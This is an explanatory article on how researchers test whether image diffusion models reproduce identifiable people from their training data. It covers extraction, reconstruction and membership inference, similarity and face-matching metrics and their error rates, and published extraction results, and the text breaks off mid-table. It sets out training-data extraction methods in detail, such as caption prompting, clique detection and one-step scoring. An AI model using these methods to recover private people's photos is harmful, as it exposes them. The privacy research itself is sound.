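# Can image diffusion models reproduce identifiable people from their training data, and how is it measured?

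## How diffusion models learn from photographs, and four ways a real person can appear in the output

An image diffusion model is a neural network that makes pictures by removing noise. Its developers take a very large collection of images, add random noise to each one, and train the network to identify the noise. The trained network can then start from noise alone and produce a new picture. DALL-E 2, Imagen and Stable Diffusion made the technique famous in 2022, and most leading text-to-image systems still use a version of it, according to *i1* (Zeng, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a Princeton study of how design choices affect these models.

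Many of the training images are photographs of people, collected from the web without asking them. Whether a model can reproduce a particular photograph is a separate question from whether it can depict a particular person, perhaps in a pose and setting that were never photographed. A test for copied photographs can therefore find none even when the output shows a recognisable person from the training data.

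### What the training set consists of

The best-documented training set is LAION-5B, which the non-profit LAION released in 2022. To build it, Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (*LAION-5B*, 2022) started with Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and extracted every image that had alt-text, the short description a web page carries for readers who cannot see the picture. They downloaded the images and scored each image-text pair with CLIP, an OpenAI system that turns pictures and text into lists of numbers, so that a picture and a fitting caption get similar lists. They discarded pairs with low scores, which removed about 90% of some 50 billion images and left 5.85 billion pairs, 2.32 billion of them with English text.

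The released dataset contains no pictures. Each entry holds an identifier, the web address of the image, its text, its height and width, the CLIP score, and automatic scores for sexual content and for watermarks. LAION explains in *Questions, answered* that it discarded the photos after scoring them, and that anyone training on the dataset has to download the images from the original sites.

If a person finds their own picture in the dataset, LAION offers to delete the entry that links to it, but says it cannot act on old releases that circulate outside its control. Deleting the entry also does not affect copies that developers have already downloaded or models they have already trained. Because web pages change, the pictures behind the links today may differ from those a developer fetched in 2022.

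Much of the research concerns the first version of Stable Diffusion because it used LAION data, which outsiders can look up. Newer models are harder to study. Zeng and colleagues note that many leading developers publish a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained network) but not its training data.

### Training: guessing the noise

The training procedure is short. Take a photograph $x$. Pick a step $t$ at random between 1 and some maximum $T$. Draw random noise $\varepsilon$ of the same size as the photograph, and mix the two:

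$$x_t = \sqrt{a_t}\,x + \sqrt{1-a_t}\,\varepsilon$$

The number $a_t$ shrinks from nearly 1 at the first step, where the photograph is almost clean, to nearly 0 at the last, where almost nothing but noise remains. The network $f$ receives the noisy picture and the step number, and outputs a guess at the noise. Its error is the squared difference between the guess and the noise that actually went in:

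$$L = \lVert \varepsilon - f(x_t, t) \rVert^2$$

The training software adjusts the weights slightly to reduce this error, then repeats the process with another photograph, another step and fresh noise. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020) introduced this simplified objective and used 1,000 steps. On its schedule, the photograph and the noise contribute about equally near step 260. By step 500, the photograph is multiplied by about 0.28 and the noise by about 0.96.

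Guessing the noise amounts to guessing the photograph, because anyone who knows the noisy picture and the noise can solve the mixing equation for what lies underneath:

$$\hat{x} = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-a_t}\,f(x_t, t)}{\sqrt{a_t}}$$

The formula doesn't reward storing pictures as such, but it could still lead to copying. Under heavy noise, many different photographs are compatible with the same static, and the guess with the smallest expected squared error is their average, which looks like a blur. But if one photograph accounts for nearly all the candidates, for example because it appears hundreds of times in the training set under the same caption, the average is more or less that photograph.

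### Generating a picture, and steering it with words

To generate, the software starts with pure noise and runs the network backwards through the steps. At each one it subtracts part of the estimated noise and usually adds back a little fresh noise. In the version of Ho and colleagues, one step is

$$x_{t-1} = \frac{x_t - k_t\,f(x_t,t)}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}} + \sigma_t z$$

where $\alpha_t = a_t/a_{t-1}$, the factor $k_t = (1-\alpha_t)/\sqrt{1-a_t}$ sets how much of the estimated noise to subtract, $z$ is the fresh noise and $\sigma_t$ sets its strength. They took all 1,000 steps, while later samplers get by with far fewer: the developers of Stable Diffusion evaluated it at 50. Coarse structure comes first and fine detail later, a progression that *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) treats as central to the whole approach. Because the starting noise is random, the same request normally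 gives a different picture each time.

A separate network called a text encoder converts the user's prompt into numbers. The first version of Stable Diffusion uses CLIP's text encoder. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, the research behind Stable Diffusion, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) fed the encoded text into the denoising network through cross-attention layers, which let each part of the picture use information from each word. The training error is the same except that the network also receives the caption $c$, so its guess becomes $f(x_t, t, c)$.

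For real people, the caption matters a great deal. If a name regularly accompanies a face in the training set, the name helps the network predict the image under the noise, and training strengthens the link between name and face. A user who later types the name can get the face. Zeng and colleagues trace a move in text encoders from CLIP to a language network named T5, and most recently to large language models. Captions still link names to faces in these newer systems.

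Developers usually amplify the effect of the prompt with what Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, call classifier-free guidance. During training they blank out the caption at random, so that one network can guess noise both with and without text. When generating, the software makes both guesses and exaggerates the difference:

$$\tilde{\varepsilon} = (1+w)\,f(x_t,t,c) - w\,f(x_t,t)$$

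At $w=0$ this is the ordinary captioned guess. Larger values push the picture towards the prompt and away from what the network would have drawn without one. Ho and Salimans found that this makes individual pictures look better and fit the prompt more closely, but also makes them resemble each other more. Software often states the strength as $1+w$, the convention in *Generative Models* (2026), where 0 means that the prompt has no effect. CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*, the developers' description of the model, gives a strength of 7.5 in its example code and reports that later checkpoints were trained with 10% of captions blanked. Two teams can test the same model at different strengths and draw from noticeably different ranges of pictures, so guidance strength is worth checking when comparing studies.

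Working on full-size images takes a lot of computation, so Rombach and colleagues first trained an autoencoder. Its encoder compresses a picture into a smaller grid of numbers, called the latent, and its decoder turns the latent back into a picture. All the noising and denoising happens on latents. In Stable Diffusion's first version, a 512-by-512 colour image of 786,432 numbers becomes a 64-by-64 grid with four values per cell, or 16,384 numbers.

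The compression loses some detail, so even if the denoising network reproduced a training latent perfectly, the decoded picture would differ slightly from the original file. A cryptographic hash, which matches only bit-for-bit identical files, would almost never flag such a copy. Researchers therefore have to rely on similarity scores with a chosen cut-off.

Current systems keep this general layout. Qwen Team's *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes an encoder that handles both text and images, an autoencoder that shrinks each side of a picture sixteenfold, and a denoising network between them. Denoising networks are now mostly transformers, the design used in language models. Developers mostly train them with flow matching, in which the network predicts the direction from noise towards the picture instead of the noise itself. Findings about Stable Diffusion's first version therefore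 describe a similar model, but only tests on today's models can show how often they copy.

### Four ways a real person can appear

**A near copy of a training photograph.** The standard example comes from *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (Carlini, Hayes and colleagues, 2023). Stable Diffusion's training set contained the Wikipedia profile picture of Ann Graham Lotz, an American evangelist, with the caption "Living in the light with Ann Graham Lotz". When prompted with only her name, the model produced almost exactly that photograph. The two images are 0.031 apart on a pixel-distance scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (the maximum).

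The output matches one particular picture throughout, and the prompt contained no part of that picture, so the match is hard to explain as a coincidence or a general impression of what she looks like. According to CompVis, the model's developers took no additional measures to remove duplicates from the dataset and had already observed some memorisation of duplicated images.

In a **partial copy**, the composition stays fixed and some details change. Webster (2023), in *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, calls such outputs "template verbatims". The clearest cases are shop pictures in which the furniture and room match a training image and only the colour of the carpet differs. Partial copies come from groups of training images that are identical except in one region, as when a seller photographs a room once and swaps in different carpets.

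Ordinary checks can miss these copies. A duplicate filter can pass the training images because no two are quite the same, and a comparison of whole pictures can pass the output because the differing carpet lowers the similarity score. Webster still found template copies in models whose developers had removed duplicates before training. The published cases are mostly products, so applying them to people is an extrapolation, but it is plausible because a studio portrait circulating with several different backgrounds would have the same structure.

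**A new likeness of someone in the training data.** Carlini and colleagues also prompted Stable Diffusion for a photograph of Barack Obama. It produced a recognisable picture of him that matched no training image. The four nearest were each more than 0.3 away, around ten times the distance in the Lotz example. The researchers did not count the picture as memorised, and called their definition "intentionally conservative" because it excludes such cases. They added that new, recognisable pictures of a person could still harm that person's privacy.

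Carlini and colleagues printed only pictures of public figures, to avoid exposing anyone else, so their illustrations are weak evidence of who is most at risk. Obama is among the most photographed people alive, and a model that can draw him may be unable to draw someone with three pictures online. A resemblance alone also doesn't prove that someone's photographs were in the training set. With billions of faces in the world, some generated ones will look like people whose pictures the developers never had.

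**A likeness supplied by the user.** Many current systems accept photographs as well as text. For example, Qwen-Image-2.0 edits uploaded pictures and generates new ones from reference images, and its developers trained it to keep the subject consistent. A user can upload a photograph of a neighbour and get a picture of the same person in a different setting. Because the user supplied the face, the result is not evidence about the training data. Someone who sees only the finished picture usually can't tell whether the face came from an upload.

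A real person can also appear in the output through fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of images. A user can fine-tune a model on a few photographs of one person and then generate new images of that person at will. The original developer may never have had those photographs, but they are now training data for the modified model, which may copy them as it might any other training images. People share such models online, and *Leveraging Model Guidance to Extract Training Data from Personalized Diffusion Models* (2024) presents a method for recovering the fine-tuning images from them. Any claim that "the model" contains or doesn't contain a person therefore has to specify which version of the model.

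### What an investigator can aim for, and with what access

Carlini and colleagues distinguish three aims, and later research has largely kept their terms. The most ambitious is extraction, which means recovering a training image without already having it. They formally define an image $x$ as extractable if some efficient procedure that does not receive $x$ produces an image $\hat{x}$ whose distance from $x$ is at most a set threshold $\delta$. The Lotz picture meets this definition. In reconstruction, the investigator already has part of a training image, such as a crop, and tries to recover the rest. The least ambitious aim is membership inference, in which the investigator has the complete image and tries only to determine whether it was in the training set.

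Results for one aim do not always apply to another. As Webster points out, extraction is generally possible for very few images, whereas a membership test can in principle succeed on a photograph that the model never reproduces. None of these aims covers the Obama picture, because each concerns a particular image. A developer could block every form of extraction and still have a model that draws a named person on demand. Recognisable likenesses therefore need separate tests, based on people rather than particular images.

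An investigator's options also depend on their access to the model. With black-box access, they can send prompts and collect pictures, but cannot control the random starting noise. With white-box access, they can run the network themselves, choose the noise, and have the model denoise any picture. White-box access matters a lot for membership tests because the investigator can add noise to a disputed photograph and measure the training error $L$ on it directly. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has white-box access. If a model is available only through a company's website, outsiders have black-box access at best, and any filters on prompts or outputs will affect what they find.

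What the investigator knows about the training set also matters, and the usual labels leave it out. Carlini and colleagues assumed an investigator who already knows the captions of some training images. They defended this assumption as a way to measure worst-case leakage, and said their main purpose was to show memorisation rather than to design the most practical attack. *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) notes that earlier extraction research as a whole relied on captions, access to the training images or other outside help.

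So a high extraction rate under these conditions does not mean that ordinary prompts would produce the same pictures. A low rate is also hard to interpret if the investigator had no captions to work from. If a model's training data is secret, even a perfect copy may go unrecognised, because nobody outside the company can check the training set for the original.

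## Measuring whether an output copies a photograph or shows a particular person

Whether an output counts as a copy depends on the similarity score and the cut-off, and either can be badly chosen. Face-recognition software can test whether an output resembles a particular person, but it also makes errors.

### Pixel distance

The simplest measure compares two pictures pixel by pixel. Write them as lists $a$ and $b$ of $d$ numbers, each between 0 and 1. Their normalised distance is

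$$\ell_2(a,b) = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_i (a_i-b_i)^2}{d}}$$

Carlini and colleagues found that saving a picture as a JPEG at quality level 50 produces an image that is, on average, a distance of 0.02 from the original. The copy of the Lotz portrait is only slightly further from its original, at 0.031.

Their definition of an extractable image leaves open both the distance measure $\ell$ and the threshold $\delta$, so they call it $(\ell, \delta)$-extraction. For Stable Diffusion they used the distance above with $\delta = 0.15$. A claim that someone extracted an image means little unless it states both the measure and the threshold.

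A second definition, $(k, \ell, \delta)$-eidetic memorisation, accounts for duplicates. An extractable image meets this definition if at most $k$ training images, including the image itself, lie within $\delta$ of it. An extractable photograph that occurs once in the training set qualifies at $k=1$, while one that occurs 300 times qualifies only at $k=300$ or above. Low values of $k$ matter most for private individuals, whose pictures rarely exist in hundreds of copies. To count duplicates, Carlini and colleagues set $\delta$ at 0.1, which tolerates compression and small brightness changes but produces very few false matches.

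The distance averages over the whole picture, so a shared background can hide a difference between two pictures. Suppose two pictures show different objects on the same grey background. The objects fill one sixteenth of the frame and differ there by 0.4, while everything else is identical. The overall distance is only 0.1, which would count as a match. Carlini and colleagues had this problem when they compared outputs with one another, so they cut each picture into 16 tiles of 128 by 128 pixels and used the largest distance between corresponding tiles. In the example, that distance is 0.4, so the pictures no longer count as a match.

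Tiling makes the test stricter, so it can't help detect partial copies. If a model reproduces a face exactly, but the face fills a tenth of the picture and the rest differs by 0.3, the overall distance is about 0.28. The largest tile distance is at least as high, so both versions of the test would miss the copied face.

### Relative distance

A fixed cut-off also applies the same standard to simple and detailed pictures, so it can flag simple ones that aren't copies. Any two blue skies, for example, have similar pixels. When Carlini and colleagues looked for copies in small models trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs, even a strict cut-off of 0.05 returned mostly blue skies and green landscapes.

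Their solution was to measure how unusual the closest match is. For an output $\hat{x}$ and its nearest training image $x$, they computed

$$\ell(\hat{x}, x; S) = \frac{\ell_2(\hat{x}, x)}{\alpha \cdot \text{average of } \ell_2(\hat{x}, y) \text{ over } y \text{ in } S}$$

where $S$ contains the 50 training images closest to the output and $\alpha = 0.5$. A score below 1 means that the nearest image is less than half as far away as those 50 are on average.

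They illustrate the point with two outputs. One, a blue sky, lies 0.06 from its nearest training image, but many other skies are about as close. The other lies 0.07 from its nearest image, while almost all the rest are more than 0.2 away. With 0.07 and 0.20 as illustrative averages for the neighbours, the scores are

$$\frac{0.06}{0.5 \times 0.07} \approx 1.7 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{0.07}{0.5 \times 0.20} = 0.7$$

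The output that is further from its nearest training image is therefore the likelier copy.

Duplicate training images can cause this test to miss a copy. If all 50 neighbours are copies of one photograph, they are all the same distance from the output, and the score is 2 however closely the output matches the photograph. *Reducing Memorisation in Generative Models via Riemannian Bayesian Inference* (2026) describes a simpler variant that compares only the nearest and second-nearest training images, so a single duplicate can hide a copy. *Learning ω-Powered Conditional Distributions with Importance-Weighted Flow Matching* (2026) therefore removes near duplicates from the training set before searching it. Without that step, the test is least reliable for heavily duplicated photographs, which are also the ones models copy most readily.

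Plain pictures also remain a source of false positives. *SolidMark* (Kriplani, Pham and colleagues, 2025) ranked 5,000 outputs of a CIFAR-10 model by a tiled version of the relative distance. Most of the ten outputs ranked as the strongest copies were blurry pictures of nearly one colour, with no detail specific to any training image.

Kriplani and colleagues propose an alternative that doesn't compare pictures. Before training, the developer adds a grey border of random brightness to each photograph. After training, the tester gives the model the photograph without its border and has it fill the border in. The brightness is unrelated to the content, so a model that gets it right more often than chance must have stored something about that particular image. The method scores every photograph, including those the model never generates. But it works only if the developer added the borders before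 training, and Kriplani and colleagues list excessive duplication as its weak point.

### SSCD and the 0.5 cut-off

Most memorisation studies now use SSCD, a neural network that Pizzi, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *A Self-Supervised Descriptor for Image Copy Detection*, built at Meta to recognise re-uploaded pictures for content moderation. It turns a picture into a list of numbers, usually 512 of them. To train it, the team altered each picture in several ways, such as cropping, blurring, recolouring or adding text, and rewarded the network for giving versions of the same picture similar lists and different pictures dissimilar ones. The score for two pictures is the cosine of the angle between their lists $E(a)$ and $E(b)$:

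$$s(a,b) = \frac{E(a)\cdot E(b)}{\lVert E(a)\rVert\,\lVert E(b)\rVert}$$

An SSCD score of 1 means the two images' lists of numbers point in the same direction, and unrelated images score near 0. Unlike pixel distance, SSCD tolerates a slight shift or a change of colour.

Pizzi and colleagues count two pictures as copies only if they come from the same source image. Two photographs of a person taken a second apart are therefore not copies, although SSCD, their copy-detection model, sometimes matches separate photographs of one scene. They designed SSCD to produce a shortlist for closer checking, and warned that precise matching often needs that further check. Memorisation studies often use the SSCD score alone to decide whether an output is a copy.

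The usual cut-off for similarity scores is 0.5. Somepalli, Singla and colleagues (2022) used it early on in *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?*, comparing 9,000 Stable Diffusion outputs with 12 million training images. About 170 outputs scored above 0.5, and they saw a significant amount of copying among these. They also said that the level of similarity that counts as replication is subjective. The cut-off therefore began as a useful way to find possible copies, with no known error rate. Kim and No (2026) later adopted it in *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings*, describing it as the most rigorous threshold in earlier research.

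The cut-off does not transfer well to collections of similar images. For pictures of human embryos, which all look alike, *Generating Synthetic Human Blastocyst Images for In-Vitro Fertilization Blastocyst Grading* (2025) raised it to 0.85 after checking how real images scored against each other. A collection of passport-style portraits might need a similar correction. Even on varied web images, *Understanding and Mitigating Copying in Diffusion Models* (2023) found high scores caused only by simple textures, and *MONET* (2026) shows false matches between pictures built on a common template. Somepalli and colleagues sensibly suggest measuring how similar the training images are to one another, then checking whether the outputs are more similar to the training images than that.

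SSCD also misses partial copies. *Exploring Local Memorization in Diffusion Models via Bright Ending Attention* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) shows pairs of outputs that copy the same region of a training image but score on opposite sides of the 0.5 threshold because their uncopied parts differ. The paper's method uses the model's internal attention patterns to locate the copied region and measures similarity only there, so it needs white-box access.

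Another remedy is to compare small patches. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinic (2025), in *The Persistence of Cultural Memory*, divide each picture into 16 patches and count how many closely match some patch of a reference image, wherever it sits. To test the measure, they built pairs of pictures with a known amount of copied material:

| True share copied | Average patch score |
| --- | --- |
| All | 0.97 |
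| 50% | 0.51 |
| 25% | 0.27 |
| None | 0.02 |

SSCD scores varied more for the partial copies. The test favours the patch measure because the copied material was pasted in as patches. The pictures were famous artworks, album covers and photographs, and a generated face that is slightly larger or turned would be harder to match.

Studies also differ in how they summarise thousands of scores. *Enhancing Privacy-Utility Trade-offs to Mitigate Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports the average, the 95th percentile and the share above 0.5. These measures can lead to different conclusions, because a model that copies in 3% of its outputs can have the same 95th percentile as one that never copies. Kriplani and colleagues recommend counting the outputs above several thresholds.

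### Error rates and human judgement

A cut-off alone doesn't tell anyone how often it produces false accusations. Majhi and Bagchi (2026), in *The Null Is the Hard Part*, estimate this with control images that the model has not memorised. They generate outputs for each control in the same way as for the suspect photograph, and score every image against its own outputs. If $m$ of $N$ controls score at least as high as the suspect, the p-value is

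$$p = \frac{1+m}{N+1}$$

If four of 999 controls score at least as high as the tested image, $p$ is 0.005. A standard correction for multiple tests limits the expected share of false discoveries among the flagged images to 5%. This procedure certified 36 of 61 images from MemBench, a benchmark of prompts that trigger copying. A version that used the highest score for each image, which allowed it to detect occasional copying, certified 46.

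The results depend heavily on the choice of controls. When Majhi and Bagchi instead ranked each photograph against random images, the test wrongly flagged 596 of 2,365 controls as copied. An output made from a photograph's own caption will usually resemble that photograph more than it resembles random pictures, even if the model copied nothing. The same problem arises when researchers prompt a model with a person's name and compare the results with photographs of that person and of strangers. The guarantee also covers the flagged set as a whole, so it does not prove that any one photograph in it was copied.

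Many studies resort to human inspection. Carlini and colleagues found 94 Stable Diffusion outputs that met their 0.15 threshold, then judged the 1,000 highest-ranked outputs by eye and reported "a further 13" near copies that had not met it. They give the total as 109, although 94 and 13 make 107. People can recognise a copy that has shifted or changed colour, but they inspect only the outputs that software has selected, so their count leaves out any copies ranked lower.

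Researchers can also come to rely on human labels as a benchmark without rechecking them. Webster released 500 prompts as candidates for memorisation and labelled 345 of them, and later studies commonly used all 500. Kim and No found that some of the prompts reproduce a training image only from particular starting noise, and that others match a different image from the intended one. When they added prompts from another benchmark, they required an SSCD score of at least 0.5 from each of ten random starts. This rule works well for studying consistent copying, but it excludes a photograph that appears in only one of ten attempts, which could still expose the person in it.

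Some researchers now use AI models to judge similarity. *CopyJudge* (2025) has several vision-language models debate how similar two pictures are, with human ratings as examples, and another model gives the final score. The method is meant to detect copyright infringement, and such scores depend on whose ratings are used as examples.

### Comparing faces

Like SSCD, a face-recognition system turns a picture into a list of numbers called an embedding. But it learns to do nearly the opposite, giving different photographs of the same person similar embeddings even when the pose, lighting and background change. The system compares embeddings, usually by cosine similarity, and reports a match if the similarity is above a threshold.

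If an output scores high on both measures against the same photograph, it is probably a near copy. If only the face score is high, the output may be a new likeness or a copied face in a changed scene. Telling these apart requires closely comparing the face region itself.

The main error rate is the false match rate, the share of comparisons between different people that the system wrongly declares a match. Raising the threshold lowers it, but makes the system miss more genuine matches. A very low rate can still produce many errors in a large search. If the false match rate is $f$ and the gallery holds $N$ other people's faces, the expected number of chance matches is $Nf$. At one in a million against 100 million faces, that is

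$$10^{8} \times 10^{-6} = 100$$

An investigator who searches a web-scale training set for a generated face should expect to find lookalikes, even if the face belongs to no real person. A match with one person chosen in advance is much stronger evidence, because there is only one chance of a false match. Whether the training set included that person is a separate problem. Vora, Krishnan and colleagues (2024) call it identity inference in *Identity-Focused Inference and Extraction Attacks on Diffusion Models*.

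### Identity leakage in generated faces

Most research on this problem concerns synthetic face datasets, which developers generate to train face-recognition systems with fewer photographs of real people. If the generated faces resemble people in the generator's training set, the dataset loses much of its privacy benefit. *Unveiling Synthetic Faces* (2024) compares every synthetic face with every real one and inspects the most similar pairs by eye. This can find striking cases, but the search would return a most similar pair even if the generator had reproduced no one.

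Borsukiewicz, Boutros and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Similarity Is Leakage*, tested the usual automated method on nine synthetic datasets. They set the matching threshold to give a false match rate of 0.1%, following guidance from Frontex, the EU's border agency, and counted the synthetic faces that matched at least one real face. Nearly all the synthetic faces matched someone in CASIA-WebFace, a dataset of 494,000 photographs. This was true even of faces from IDiff-Face, whose developers had not used CASIA-WebFace. Borsukiewicz and colleagues call such matches "Phantom Leakage".

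This result is expected, because at a false match rate of 0.1%, each generated face should match about 494 of 494,000 photographs by chance. Some of the matches may still be genuine, since datasets scraped from the web often include the same people.

The arithmetic is only a rough guide. It predicts about 70 chance matches for each face compared with FFHQ's 70,000 photographs, yet one recogniser found any match for only 1.1% of the faces in one synthetic dataset. Borsukiewicz and colleagues had set their thresholds on a different collection of photographs, and the error rate was evidently different for these images. The choice of recogniser matters even more. For the same pair of datasets, HyperFace and CelebA, measured leakage was 0.3% with one recogniser and 97.4% with another.

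Raw similarity scores are also hard to interpret. *VariFace* (2024) reports that most of its 10,000 synthetic identities have a similarity of only about 0.2 to their closest match in CASIA-WebFace, and concludes that most are new people. But in tests by Borsukiewicz and colleagues, the recogniser EdgeFace counts two faces as a match at a similarity of just 0.23. *VariFace* used a different recogniser, so the two numbers can't be compared directly, but the EdgeFace threshold shows that a score of 0.2 is not necessarily low.

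Borsukiewicz and colleagues propose a measure that uses natural lookalikes as the baseline. For each synthetic face, they find the most similar real face. For each real face, they find the most similar face of a different person. They average the similarities over five recognisers and compute

$$SO = 100 \int f_S(x)\,F_R(x)\,dx$$

Here $f_S$ is the distribution of the synthetic faces' best scores, and $F_R(x)$ is the share of real faces whose best score is at most $x$. The result, called Scaled Overlap, is the percentage chance that a randomly chosen synthetic face is closer to its nearest real face than a randomly chosen real face is to the nearest face of another real person. A value of 50 means synthetic faces are no closer to real people than real people are to each other. Scaled Overlap is calculated both for single images and for identities, where all the embeddings of one person are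 averaged.

Three synthetic datasets exceeded 50 at the identity level:

| Synthetic dataset | Real dataset | Single images | Identities |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CemiFace | WebFace4M | 53.7 | 93.3 |
| SFace2 | CASIA-WebFace | 29.7 | 68.5 |
| IDNet | CASIA-WebFace | 26.1 | 57.1 |

In CemiFace, the only one of the three made with a diffusion model, five of the 55 images for each identity were copies of real photographs that the developers had included. Without them, the single-image score fell to about 49, while the identity score stayed at about 89. The remaining images were no closer to real photographs than expected, but the people in them still resembled real people far too closely, which a test for copied images alone would have missed.

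The CemiFace result is weaker evidence about what a diffusion model retains from training. Borsukiewicz and colleagues attribute it to conditioning, in which the developers guided the generator with information about real faces. This is closer to a user uploading a photograph than to a model producing a face from a name.

Scaled Overlap also describes whole datasets, so it cannot identify whose face has leaked. For individual cases, Borsukiewicz and colleagues still recommend direct similarity scores from several face recognisers, because single systems make errors on distorted, partly hidden or sharply turned faces. Wrong labels can also raise the baseline, because a real dataset that lists one person under two names appears to contain an extremely close pair of lookalikes. The researchers therefore suggest treating a Scaled Overlap value slightly below 50 as the limit.

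They use one threshold per recogniser for everybody, without separate error rates for demographic groups. But face-recognition systems make false matches more often for some groups than for others. Suppose the false-match rate is one in a million overall but one in 100,000 among older women. Searching 100 million older women's faces for a generated older woman would then give about 1,000 chance matches, not the 100 that the overall rate predicts. An investigator who relied on the overall rate would find leakage concentrated in that group even if the model reproduced faces from every group equally often.

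## Extraction from released models

The Lotz portrait came from a large search for training photographs in finished models. In 2023, Carlini and colleagues tried to extract them from Stable Diffusion, which anyone could download, and Imagen, a Google model that was not public. They prompted each model with captions and checked whether the generated images were copies.

### The search for duplicated photographs

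Carlini and colleagues expected Stable Diffusion to be far more likely to reproduce duplicated training images than unique ones, so they looked for duplicates first. Comparing 160 million training images pixel by pixel would have taken too much computation, so they used CLIP to find near duplicates. They then took the 350,000 most duplicated images and generated 500 images from each one's caption, 175 million in all. A fast sampling setting cut the computation about tenfold, with a slight loss of quality.

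The researchers needed an automatic way to find likely copies among 175 million pictures. Each run starts from different random noise, so a caption normally gives a different picture each time. If many runs give nearly the same picture, the model has probably memorised it. The test links two of a caption's 500 outputs if they are close on the tiled pixel distance. It flags the caption if at least 10 outputs form a clique, a group in which every picture is close to every other. Looking only for pairs of close outputs produced more false alarms.

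The test doesn't use the training images, so an outsider who has only a caption could run it. Carlini and colleagues then checked the candidates against the training set, which gave the 94 copies under their formal definition and 109 with inspection by eye. The test could identify 50 copies with no false positives.

In 58% of the extracted images, the main subject was a recognisable person. Another 17% showed products for sale, and 14% were logos or posters. The 58% is a share of the extracted images, not the chance that a person in the training set will be copied. Calculating that chance would require knowing how many people the 350,000 images showed.

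Imagen has 2 billion parameters, compared with Stable Diffusion's 890 million. For Imagen, the researchers tested only the 1,000 most duplicated training images, again generating 500 outputs for each. They also tried to extract unusual images from both models, choosing the training images whose CLIP embeddings were farthest from their 1,000 nearest neighbours.

| Model | Images tried | Copies found | Rate |
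| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stable Diffusion | 350,000 most duplicated | 94 (109 with inspection) | 0.027% (0.031%) |
| Imagen | 1,000 most duplicated | 23 | 2.3% |
| Stable Diffusion | 10,000 most unusual | 0 | 0% |
| Imagen | 500 most unusual | 3 | 0.6% |

The three unusual images from Imagen matter most for private individuals because each appeared only once in the training data. A model can therefore reproduce a photograph that doesn't have hundreds of copies on the web. Imagen's training set is secret, so the researchers could not show what these pictures were.

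Carlini and colleagues concluded that Imagen is less private than Stable Diffusion, and suggested that its greater capacity, longer training and smaller dataset explain the difference. They may be right, but the difference in extraction rates is weaker evidence for this than it appears. Imagen's rate on duplicated images is about 74 times higher, but the Imagen search covered only the most heavily duplicated ones. The totals alone can't rule out that all 94 of Stable Diffusion's copies came from its own 1,000 most duplicated images, in which case its rate there would be 9.4%, well above Imagen's.

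The comparison on unusual images is fairer, because the 10,000 tested on Stable Diffusion include its own 500 most unusual. Imagen copied three of its 500 most unusual images, and Stable Diffusion copied none of its 500. If the two models were equally prone to copying, there would still be a one-in-eight chance that all three copies came from Imagen.

### What the search could miss

The Stable Diffusion rate is also a poor estimate for the whole training set. The search favoured duplicated images, which raises the rate, and most of the extracted images had at least 100 near duplicates. The search may also have covered only part of the data, since Somepalli and colleagues describe a first training stage with over 2 billion images and Carlini and colleagues examined 160 million.

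Because the test requires 10 matching outputs, it usually misses photographs that a model copies only occasionally. If a caption reproduces a certain photograph in 1% of outputs, 500 outputs will contain five copies on average, and the count will reach 10 only about 3% of the time. Yarkoni, Sharif and Livni (2025), in *Reconstructing Template-Memorized Images from Natural Prompts*, found training images that were reproduced fewer than 10 times, some of them only once.

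This also affects the lists of memorised images that later researchers use, because a test that requires outputs from different runs to match will mostly find images that the model copies nearly every time. When Majhi and Bagchi audited 61 listed images, they needed only two outputs per image to reach their full count of 36 certified copies. A photograph that the model reproduces once in 200 attempts would be much harder to find, so its absence from a list doesn't show that the model can't reproduce it.

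A failed extraction generally does not show that a photograph is absent from the model, because another caption, more attempts or a different method might still recover it.

### Copies from random captions

Somepalli and colleagues had chosen captions at random instead of targeting duplicated images. They generated one image for each of 9,000 captions, which came from the same 12 million training images that they searched for matches. About 170 of the outputs (1.9%) scored above 0.5 on SSCD, which is about 60 times the rate that Carlini and colleagues found for heavily duplicated images.

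Most of this gap probably comes from the definition of a copy. Somepalli and colleagues counted a single reproduced object or background as a copy and accepted a match with any of the 12 million images. None of their outputs matched the picture whose caption they had used as the prompt, but certain phrases produced matches to other training images. For instance, adding a stock phrase for canvas prints to an unrelated description produced one particular sofa about 20% of the time.

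A high score on a picture of a person doesn't necessarily mean the model copied the person. In two of the published examples, which come from captions about film stars arriving at awards events, the model reused only the background of a training photograph.

The true rate of this looser kind of copying is probably higher than 1.9%, because the 12 million images searched were less than 0.6% of the training data. Somepalli and colleagues note that Stable Diffusion also reproduced Munch's *The Scream*, which was in the training data but outside the part they searched.

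Two other released models showed no clear copying in the same study. One was trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and none of its 100,000 outputs was an exact copy. The other was trained only on 30,000 celebrity portraits. Its outputs were on average no closer to the training portraits than those portraits were to one another, although some looked very similar.

### Finding copies in one step

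Generating 500 finished pictures per caption takes a lot of computation. Webster found that running the model for a single denoising step can be enough to spot memorisation. The result is a blur for most captions, but it can already be sharp for a memorised picture.

With white-box access, Webster scored each caption $c$ by how much the network changed the starting noise:

$$\text{DCS}(c) = \lVert \sigma_1\varepsilon - D(\sigma_1\varepsilon, c)\rVert^2$$

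Here $\sigma_1\varepsilon$ is the noise at full strength and $D$ is the network's guess at the clean image. A high score indicates a likely copy. Webster scored the captions of the 2 million most duplicated images this way and kept the top 30,000. In a second test, which needs only the output images, Webster generated four one-step images per caption and checked whether edges appeared in the same places. Webster estimated that this test took about 2,000 times fewer network runs than generating 500 images.

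Webster then sorted the copies into three classes. In an exact copy, the model reproduces the training image paired with the caption. In a retrieved copy, it reproduces a different training image almost exactly. The third class is partial copies, also called template copies. The search on Stable Diffusion's first version led to the list of 500 candidate prompts, and Webster tried prompts from it on other models.

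| Model | Duplicates removed before training? | Exact | Retrieved | Template |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stable Diffusion 1 | No | 71 | 37 | 45 |
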